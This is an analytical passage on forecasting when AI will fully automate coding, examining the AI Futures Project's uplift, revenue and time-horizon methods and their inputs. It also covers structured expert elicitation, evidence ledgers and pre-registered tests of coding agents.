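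Evidence about a forecaster's motives would have to come from how she worked, and the most useful kind would be a dated record of each input and the output it gave. If she sets every input before seeing the model's date and doesn't change any afterwards, she can't have tuned them to that date, although she may have guessed which way each would move it. If she changes three inputs after an unwelcome result and none after a welcome one, readers have good reason to be suspicious. *AI 2027* appears to have no such record, and its scenario and research were revised together.

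Corrections offer another test of whether a forecaster is defending a preferred answer, and the commenter on Cotra's report came close to proposing it. When someone finds an error, a motivated forecaster will tend to adjust other inputs to get the old answer back, while an honest one will accept the new answer. Lifland accepted a change of 27 months and published the result, which is much more likely if he wasn't determined to defend a particular date. This doesn't rule out milder bias in the original inputs, because by then he was correcting mistakes in public with his critics watching.

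The bug brought the date forward, and so did the argument the authors withdrew, that companies' shorter delays in releasing models supported a superexponential curve. This shared direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because titotal already thought the model was bad, and people who think a date is too early look hardest for mistakes that made it early. A fairer count would also include mistakes found by a critic who thought the forecast was too late.

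## The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecast from coding speed-up

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model with one that forecast the date of full coding automation mainly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. In August 2026, it added a method based on uplift, the coding speed-up that staff polls and developer trials try to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) attribute the change to two weaknesses of time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to count as an Automated Coder (AC), which a company would keep over its human programmers. Forecasters can also get very different dates if they disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

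### Three inputs

The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. The forecast is then

months to AC = d × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where U_now is today's coding uplift at AI companies, U_AC is the uplift at the milestone, and d is the number of months the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, 20x and 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

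The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Input changed | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift at the milestone is the hardest of the three to know, but it matters least, because even raising it to 100x would add only a year. Today's uplift matters much more if it is close to 1x, because each halving of the gain over 1x adds one doubling. Lowering the estimate from 2x to 1.5x therefore adds five months, lowering it from 2x to 1.25x adds ten, and at exactly 1x the formula gives no date.

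### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo based his 2x on three sources. He treats the 1.04x from METR's second developer trial as roughly a lower bound. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview is at the high end. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x falls between them, but it covers all AI R&D labour, and Kokotajlo presumes that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

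He doesn't say how he weighed the three estimates. The low one, 1.04x, is out of date because METR's trial began in August 2025. If it was right at the end of that year, eight months of growth had already happened by the time of the forecast, and the wait would be about 36 months instead of 44.

He started with a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's staff surveys. He lengthened it to 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had a "subjective sense" that the trend is slower. This deference adds six months to the forecast, and readers can't recompute it.

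Greenblatt's published estimates allow a rough comparison. He thought AI made engineers at the leading companies 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast at the start of April. A gain that grows from 0.4 to 0.6 in three months doubles every 5.1 months, which is almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure. But if each estimate is only accurate to the nearest tenth, the doubling time could be from 3.4 to 10 months.

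METR's survey of 349 technical workers suggests a slower trend. The median respondent's answers were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. These imply a doubling time of about 7 months, which would move AC to early 2029. However, the respondents were estimating the value of their work, and many don't work at AI companies.

The project's full model gives a median uplift of 32x at the milestone. The project lowered this to 20x because the model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

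### From 1.25x to 4x

The 3.5-month doubling time depends on two surveys. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, staff gave a median uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview, released the following April. The gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months.

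The AI Futures Project then corrected for Mythos Preview being ahead of the long-run trend on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index. Treating the model as though it had come out when the trend predicted stretched the doubling time to 3.5 months. At that rate, 3.6 doublings take about twelve and a half months, so the correction in effect moves Mythos Preview's release to October 2026. The correction makes sense if the model was a one-off leap. If Anthropic's progress had sped up for good, as METR's November report suggests, the correction removes a real acceleration, and a doubling time of two months is more accurate. Kokotajlo's other inputs would then put AC less than nine months away.

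The two surveys also differ in ways the correction doesn't account for. Anthropic chose the first group from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x came from a poll of 130 people on Slack. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so a broader sample might have started below 1.25x, and the growth would then be even steeper. On the other hand, a few very high answers can pull a geometric mean above the median.

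A survey from February 2026, between the two, suggests that the switch to a different kind of average doesn't explain most of the rise. Its median answer for Opus 4.6 was 2x. Since the earlier median was 1.25x, the gain in speed rose from 25% to 100%, which is two doublings in four to five months, or about one every two months. However, only 16 people answered the February survey, and Anthropic had picked them differently from the first group.

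The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias had grown significantly. Whether that is right depends on what the employees exaggerate.

| What staff exaggerate | True uplift, first survey | True uplift, second survey | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25x | 4x | 3.6 |
| The gain, by a factor of 3 | 1.08x | 2x | 3.6 |
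| The whole multiplier, by a factor of 1.2 | 1.04x | 3.33x | 5.8 |
| The whole multiplier, by a factor of 1.49 | 0.84x | 2.68x | Undefined |

If people overstate the gain by a fixed factor, the factor cancels out and the AI Futures Project is right, but if they overstate the whole multiplier, it doesn't cancel. Correcting for a 1.2x overstatement of the multiplier raises the number of doublings from 3.6 to 5.8 and cuts the doubling time from 3.5 months to about 2.2. The last row uses the factor by which developers overstated their speed in METR's first trial. Correcting by that factor turns the first survey's 1.25x into a slowdown, so the gain starts below zero and has no doubling time.

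As a result, trusting the staff's estimates less makes the forecast for full automation earlier. A forecaster who takes both surveys at face value uses 4x today and a doubling time of 3.5 months, and gets a wait of about nine months. One who thinks staff exaggerate their speed by a factor of 1.2 has to use 3.33x and 2.2 months, and gets six and a half months. Nobody should believe this result. It occurs because 1.25x is so close to 1x that a small correction removes most of the gain, which makes the later growth look enormous.

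The bias could also have grown, since staff answered the second survey while Mythos Preview was still new to them. If the comparable figure was really 2.5x, the gain grew sixfold, and the doubling time over the stretched period is 4.8 months. Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code output was also 2.5x, although he was estimating the uplift to a researcher's whole job. So 5 months is defensible, but the surveys could reasonably support any doubling time from 2 to 5 months.

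The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the evidence is thin. When a reader of an earlier post complained that almost everything except METR's study was subjective reporting, the project's reply began, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift."

### Faster programmers or no programmers

Another reader asked why a coding speed-up should be evidence about whether AI can replace programmers. If AI multiplies what programmers produce, a company with no programmers still produces nothing, however large the multiplier. This reader wanted evidence that AI can work independently of human coders, and thought it should count for much more than evidence that AI makes them faster.

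Someone replying in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that AIs will do a growing share of the coding until they do all of it, so uplift can serve as a proxy for how close they are to that point. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If AI does a share s of the coding in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, uplift is 1 / (1 − s). At 2x uplift, AI does half the coding, and at 20x it does 95%.

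Whether the company could manage without its engineers depends on the remaining 5% of the work. If AI can do that part too, only more slowly than people, the company could manage without them. If AI can't do it at all, firing the engineers would stop the work, so the company would keep them even at 50x uplift. Patel's argument about one missing ability applies here, since uplift could rise steadily for years while AI still lacked that ability.

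The milestone could also arrive at a much lower uplift. If an AI were equally good at every coding task and produced exactly as much as the company's whole engineering staff, the company would be indifferent between losing the AI and losing the people. That would put it on the threshold of AC, yet the AI and the staff together would produce only twice as much as the staff alone. Real AIs are much better at some coding tasks than others. By the time they can do the hardest ones, they will probably do the easy ones thousands of times faster than people, so 20x or 32x is a more sensible guess than 2x. But that guess depends on how uneven AI's abilities will be, which a survey about speed doesn't measure.

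The reader later decided that the objection applies in both directions. Programmers' uplift might stop growing while managers with no coding experience get more and more software directly from AI, or the best programmers' uplift might go far past 32x before any manager turns to AI first. The reader suggested a more direct measure of autonomy: the coding experience of employees at small companies that have shipped software. Someone could collect that data without access to an AI company.

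### Three methods, one date

The August update also added a third method, based on revenue. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The leading AI developer's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC, and the model converts that revenue into an ECI score.

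Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project expected growth to slow and used a median of 5 to 7 times a year. At 5 times a year, revenue takes 43% longer to reach any given level than at 10 times. Departing from the past trend made their forecast later, which is some evidence that they weren't choosing inputs to get an early date.

Several readers distrusted this method anyway. A company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works on its own, and one reader thought much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from suppliers financing their own customers. Competition could also hold revenue down while capabilities rise.

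Kokotajlo was struck that he got "basically the same answer, independently" from uplift, revenue and time horizons. He had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results in his head, so he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

The more independent the methods are, the more confidence it deserves. Each method estimates how capable an AI must be to count as AC, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. The same model then simulates how quickly companies will reach that level, using the same projections of computing power and staff and the same assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be later. Halstead, whose forecast first appeared in this update, points out that nobody had updated those projections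 since December.

The same person also chose the inputs for all three estimates. Someone who feels that AC is about a year and a half away will tend to guess a revenue level and a time horizon that seem about as far away, even without calculating. Averaging three equally uncertain estimates cuts the error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

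Comparing the forecasters shows how much depends on the person. These are their final forecasts for AC from August:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men used the same methods, model and evidence, and talk to each other regularly, yet their medians span more than two years. One reader of the August post found this odd and said that if the three couldn't persuade each other, studying their work was unlikely to change the reader's mind much. Another found the disagreement itself informative. Publishing separate medians is more honest than giving a single averaged date, because it shows readers that the choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of method.

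### Choosing inputs before seeing the date

After the dispute over *AI 2027*, the project took more care to avoid fitting inputs to a preferred answer. Its forecasters did their best not to look at results while choosing inputs, but concede that they may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also disclose that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

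Lifland ended up with the latest median of the three, so nothing suggests that he used this to bring the date forward. But Kokotajlo may not have chosen his inputs entirely blind to the dates either. He lengthened his doubling time partly because of Lifland's sense of the trend, which Lifland may have formed after seeing the dates.

Setting the inputs blind is also a weaker safeguard when people know the model this well. By August, all three knew roughly what date the April version gave and which way each input would move it. Having someone outside the project collect the inputs and run the model would be a stronger safeguard. Readers who disagree can still enter their own inputs on the model's website and see the new date.

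The AI Futures Project also publishes the model's date separately from each forecaster's all-things-considered forecast, so readers can see what the forecaster changed by hand. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, to reflect how closely events had followed the *AI 2027* scenario.

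Lifland moved his date later because the model might have undiscovered mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data. He had also moved the old model's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by August he was glad he had, because 2030 looked more accurate to him. But neither date had arrived, so he was judging that adjustment by his current opinion.

Adjusting each milestone by hand can also create contradictions. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work was November 2028, a month before his median for AI that only replaces AI researchers. Mental work includes AI research, so the broader milestone can't sensibly have the earlier date. The error is small, and readers could find it only because he published both dates.

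### What moved the dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. This December update moved the project's median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. Most of the change came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and less from events since April.

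This should make readers wary of narrow forecasts from any version of the model. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in August 2026 ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. One round of modelling improvements had moved the median by at least that much.

In the December post, he also mostly went with the model's date for AC over his own earlier one. He felt that AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five, but thought this intuition was probably wrong. He still gave it some weight because he had written his successful 2021 forecast almost entirely from intuition.

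By April 2026, the forecast dates were moving earlier instead of later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from METR's new version of its time-horizon measure, which showed a faster trend, and from recent models staying on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

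Kokotajlo made one change purely on judgement. He had thought an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to count as AC, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each accounts for about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his forecast. It would account for less if the doublings were getting faster. The authors mention no such cut by Lifland, whose date moved by a similar amount, so the faster trend was probably enough to explain most of the shift.

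A reasonable argument for the cut is that if a model with a fairly short horizon is already this useful, full automation may not need as long a horizon as he had thought. But he doesn't say what impressed him or why he chose one year instead of two. Opus 4.6 also shortened his forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through the impression it made on him, and the two are unlikely to be independent.

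The authors gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automation even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought AC was possible by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some people there do think so must be some evidence for it. This is correct as a matter of probability, but the evidence is weak because large AI companies would probably have a few such people whether or not AC is possible by then.

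The August update moved Kokotajlo's median about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. This change is harder to divide between data and judgement because the same update added two methods, revised several inputs and fixed an approximation that would have made AC arrive too soon. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which readers couldn't yet see, also led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves.

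The AI Futures Project also now states that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. It had previously implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The new condition is clearer, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because if a government or company holds back development and AC doesn't arrive by the forecast date, the forecast hasn't been tested.

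### A result the model gave under 4%

On 10 November, less than three months after the August forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated them in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. They estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

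The forecasters now all think that AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median had moved from around 2030 to 2027. If they are right, a superhuman coder will also arrive by then, and the adjustment Lifland was glad about in August will have moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

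The AI Futures Project's model had given the speed-up a very low probability, which raised the question of whether to keep using it. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 20% chance, METR's estimate would favour the rival by at least five to one. The AI Futures Project kept its model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7x speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This forecast depends on the small fraction of simulations that fit, whose inputs the forecasters had considered improbable. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

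They therefore also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027. In August, their favourite method had been to extend the trend in self-reported labour uplift. The obvious worry was that enthusiastic employees would make this forecast too early, but by November it gave the latest date of all their methods, mid-2028.

METR's estimate might also mean that Kokotajlo's 2x was too low, since a speed-up of 1.7x would require a labour uplift of about 3.7x under Greenblatt's formula. But the bottom of METR's range gives an uplift of only 1.7x, the same as Greenblatt's private estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said in a statement quoted by Mother Jones that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

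Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the change was in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting, and he asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying about their own pace. One answer is that the companies benefit from seeming to progress quickly, so METR's agreement is stronger evidence than another statement from them. Still, the AI Futures Project names this single report as the biggest influence on its new forecast.

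Naam objects that forecasts like these don't match records of real work. He writes that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could handle inside the company with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. His data come mostly from OpenAI because Anthropic hasn't released comparable records, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. The two companies may be progressing at different speeds, or agents may be improving much faster on well-specified tests than on everyday research. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing its agents' success rates on internal tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI has done.

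## Structured elicitation and a written evidence record

The AI Futures Project's forecasters had to estimate many quantities that nobody could measure, and readers could not tell how good each forecaster was at estimating them. Risk analysts in other fields often have the same problem. Some use structured expert elicitation, in which experts answer the same precisely worded questions under fixed rules, and an analyst combines the answers by a method chosen in advance.

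### Testing the experts first

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best known method of its kind. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every question, including the ones she really needs answered, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
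3. She compares the test answers with the truth and gives each expert a calibration score.
4. She gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. She multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the calibration score as a p-value. This is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly through bad luck. For N test questions,

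calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p))

where s is the share of true answers in an interval, p is the expected share, the sum runs over the four intervals, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A perfect match scores 1.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score counteracts this by measuring how far the expert's distribution is from an even spread over the plausible values.

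Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. For Anna, five true answers fall between her low and middle values, four between her middle and high values, and one above her high value. Her calibration score is 0.68. Ben gives much narrower ranges, and six of the ten true answers fall outside them, three at each end, so his score is 0.0018. Even if his narrower ranges earn him twice her information score, he gets only about 0.5% of the total weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, so an overconfident expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

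Experts are often overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. None of the people who contributed to the AI forecasts and surveys in the earlier sections were tested this way before their numbers were used.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

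*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compares Cooke's weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Cooke's weights did better in all but one. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so the result isn't independent evidence that the weights were good.

A fairer test would use the real questions, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the test questions and score the weighted forecasts on the others. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, Cooke's method beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 1 in 1,500.

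That is strong evidence, but on the held-back questions Cooke's weights gave less well-calibrated answers than equal weights did. They got a better combined score because their ranges were much narrower. Someone who worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights from the same results.

Researchers also have to decide how to split the questions between setting the experts' weights and scoring the results. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts by other researchers to do this. An analyst who sets the weights with only a few questions can't distinguish good experts from lucky ones, but if she uses most of the questions, she has few left for scoring. With ten questions, using 80% to set the weights leaves two.

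A group can get part of the benefit without test questions. In a draft paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of getting a single best estimate from a group, using the simple average of the experts' medians as the baseline. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved on that baseline by 29%. Using performance weights instead of equal weights raised the improvement to 58%. So a group that has no test questions should still ask for ranges and combine them, rather than averaging everyone's best guess. Anthropic asked its staff for a single productivity multiplier each, so their answers can't be combined this way.

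### Estimating twice in private

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is easier to run because it doesn't depend on test questions. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, gives the steps:

1. The organiser recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The organiser combines the estimates and shows everyone the results.
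4. The experts discuss them with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second private, anonymous estimate, and the organiser averages these.

In the discussion, people can share evidence and discover that they have read the question differently. They don't have to agree at the end. The second estimate is also private, so an expert can ignore a confident senior colleague without having to say so.

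*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups and working remotely, estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers later compared the estimates with what happened. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and a round of discussion improved both. This was a single trial in a field very different from AI, but it did test forecasts of the future made by people with widely varying expertise.

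IDEA would have avoided the one-sided follow-up to Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6. All 16 respondents would have discussed what "drop-in replacement" meant and then answered again in private, so the number of yes answers could have risen or fallen.

The protocol's private first estimates would show how much the AI Futures Project's three forecasters disagree before they talk to each other.

But IDEA can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the 16 Anthropic staff members had all misjudged Opus 4.6 in the same way, talking to each other might only have made them more confident.

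### Where test questions about AI could come from

A good test question resembles the question of real interest and has an answer that the experts don't know. AI research produces many suitable results, but companies and evaluators usually publish them before anyone asks experts to predict them.

METR's first developer trial shows how structured elicitation could work, because METR asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. If METR had asked for ranges and done the same for ten other trials, it could have calculated calibration scores. AI companies could write similar questions from their own records. For example, in March 2026 OpenAI could have asked outside forecasters to predict its agents' October success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

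Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. They also describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress. The superforecasters missed by the widest margins and still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. A good general forecasting record is therefore no substitute for testing a person's forecasts about AI.

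In a period when AI keeps beating expectations, though, a test on AI will give the most weight to people who always expect fast progress, including those who expect it for bad reasons. If progress then slows, the group will be overconfident in fast progress. An analyst can reduce this risk by including questions where AI did worse than expected, such as one about METR's trial.

The test questions may also depend on each other, but the formula for the calibration score treats them as independent. If ten questions are all about benchmark scores in the same year, one surprisingly good model could put every true answer above an expert's range. The formula would count this as ten mistakes instead of one and reduce her weight to almost nothing.

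The hardest problem is whether forecasting skill transfers. Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration in one area doesn't guarantee it in another. For example, a forecaster could be excellent at predicting next year's benchmark scores and poor at predicting when a company could do without its programmers. Test questions can still identify people who are overconfident even about the near future, and there is little reason to trust those people's ranges for 2035.

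### A ledger of the evidence

Better methods for asking experts don't help much if the experts all rely on the same poorly documented evidence. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, and published his August 2026 audit after finding that the data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions.

He assembled a record of 62 AI systems and 144 events, which he calls an evidence ledger. An event might be a model's release, a test result, a correction to a benchmark or a discovery that a model had seen the test questions in training. The entries are dated, and every substantive result has a source and a grade for the quality of its evidence. Readers can therefore check which results changed when a benchmark did, or which conclusions depend on one organisation.

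One of his aims was to relate the computing power used to train a model to its METR time horizon, but only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had estimates of computing power but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon but 19 had no estimate of computing power. Anyone who fits a curve to the seven systems with both figures is therefore using only closed systems, and those seven may not be typical.

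Costa also compared the first version of METR's time-horizon measure with the version that replaced it. He fitted a line on a logarithmic scale to seven models measured on both and got a slope of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new one.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time, discussed in the previous section, from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new version. A slope of 1.21 alone would reduce 5.5 months to about 4.6, which suggests that more than half of the change could have come from measuring the same models differently. This isn't a reason to reject his update, since the new version has more long tasks and may well be more accurate. But a forecaster should record the effect of a new measurement separately from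 news about better models.

Costa proposes that anyone who publishes a dated forecast should include at least six things:

- what exactly the forecast is about
- which version of each benchmark it uses, and how the versions relate
- the exact model, tools, scoring method and computing budget behind each result
- the cases in which both quantities in the claimed relationship were measured, and how the forecaster treats missing ones
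- the sources, and how far they depend on each other
- a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method against outcomes

The uplift method in the AI Futures Project's August forecast does well on the first item but does poorly on the fourth because its 3.5-month doubling time came from only two staff surveys.

Costa chose his 62 systems partly for their usefulness to his planned analysis, so his percentages describe his sample, not the whole field. He also used only public evidence. He acknowledges that AI companies may have much fuller records, but these would help outside forecasters only if the companies shared them.

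### Who has reproduced the forecasts

Publishing a record achieves little if nobody uses it. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that influential forecasting models usually come from one person or a small team, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them, look for coding errors or test other assumptions.

This is the reviewers' judgement, and they give no count of models or attempted reproductions. They also didn't search the literature by fixed rules, as a systematic review would. Much of the field's work appears on blogs and forums, where reproductions are easy to miss, such as titotal's and Johnson's reruns of the *AI 2027* code. But those reruns support the reviewers' concern, because titotal found a bug that nobody had caught before publication.

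Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams rerun Cotra's biological anchors model and similar ones, build alternative models with different structures, and compile a table of each model's assumptions. The table would probably take the least work, and it would let readers see quickly why two models give different forecasts.

Language models wrote drafts for the review, and the human reviewers found citations with wrong dates, misattributed quotations and papers that didn't exist. They checked every reference against its original. Anyone who asks a model to maintain an evidence ledger will have to check its entries the same way.

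### What written reasons reveal

Readers of an AI forecast usually can't look up the forecaster's track record, so they tend to judge the argument. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of written reasons is related to accuracy.

They used 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They listed 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases to estimate a probability, relying on gut feeling or expressing extreme confidence. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on every pattern, for about $400 in total. The researchers combined the scores into one measure of quality and compared it with the forecasts' accuracy.

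For single forecasts, the correlation between quality and accuracy was 0.19, so quality accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Forecasts are often wrong despite good reasoning, and careless ones can be right by luck. When the researchers averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the correlation rose to 0.51, and quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

The measure was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues divided the forecasts into nine equal groups by the quality of their reasons. They scored each forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome, then compared that score with the score for the median of recent forecasts by other people. The lowest group did worse than this median by 0.13 and the third lowest by 0.04. Among the six higher groups, quality made much less difference.

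Tournament participants who rated a subset of the explanations tended to favor longer ones. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which was itself almost uncorrelated with accuracy. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model-based measure on the same subset. In a later study with different questions, human ratings did slightly better than the measure on single forecasts (0.19 compared with 0.16), but the measure was still better at identifying accurate forecasters.

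These results don't justify ranking AI forecasters directly, because the tournament's questions were about geopolitics and most resolved within months. Karpathy's remark that AGI "just feels like a decade" away would probably count as gut feeling, which was associated with lower accuracy in the tournament, but a single explanation is weak evidence either way. The finding about length seems more likely to carry over. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both publish long, detailed explanations, and readers may trust their dates too much just because of that.

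The findings are also only correlations. A forecaster who learns which patterns score well could add a base rate and some doubts to an explanation without changing the forecast. In the tournament, forecasters' past accuracy predicted their future accuracy better than the quality of their reasons did (correlations of 0.70 and 0.55).

### A record of 20 tasks

Written reasons are easier to check when the author must commit to them before seeing the result. Suppose the engineer with the billing program wants to test a new coding agent in a way that others can audit. Before she gets access to it, she chooses 20 tasks from her work and writes a test of success for each. She expects the agent to complete 60% of the tasks if fast progress is coming and 45% if slow progress is.

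The agent completes 12. If the tasks are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(0.60 / 0.45)^12 × (0.40 / 0.55)^8 ≈ 2.5

By Bayes' rule in its odds form, this moves her probability of fast progress from 20% to 38%.

But the tasks all come from one engineer's job, and the same agent attempts them all. A standard formula for the number of independent tasks that they are worth is

effective tasks = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

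where r is the average correlation between the results of any two tasks, given one of the hypotheses. If r is about 0.16, her 20 tasks count as five. She then raises the likelihood ratio to the power 5/20, which gives about 1.25, and her probability rises only to 24%.

A correlation of 0.16 is easy to reach. She would get it if, under either hypothesis, the agent's true success rate on her kind of work could easily be 20 percentage points above or below the rate she expects. Adding similar tasks would barely help, because at that correlation even a thousand of them would provide only about as much evidence as six independent ones. She would learn more from a few tasks in a different kind of work, or from another company's agent.

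She can work out her response to each possible result before the test:

| Tasks completed | Forecast if all 20 are independent | Forecast if they count as five |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 12 | 38% | 24% |
| 14 | 67% | 30% |

The table commits her to lowering her forecast if the agent completes ten tasks or fewer, even if some of the completed ones are spectacular. Like setting a model's inputs blind, it prevents her from deciding what a result means after she has seen it.

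An auditor would need the following record:

| Item | What she writes down | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | All 20 tasks and their tests of success, with the date she fixed them | Whether she chose tasks to suit the result |
| Model version | The agent's exact version and the dates of use | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Set-up | Instructions, tools, time limit and spending limit | Whether a better set-up could explain the successes |
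| All attempts | One counted attempt per task, plus every rerun and crash | Whether she left out failures |
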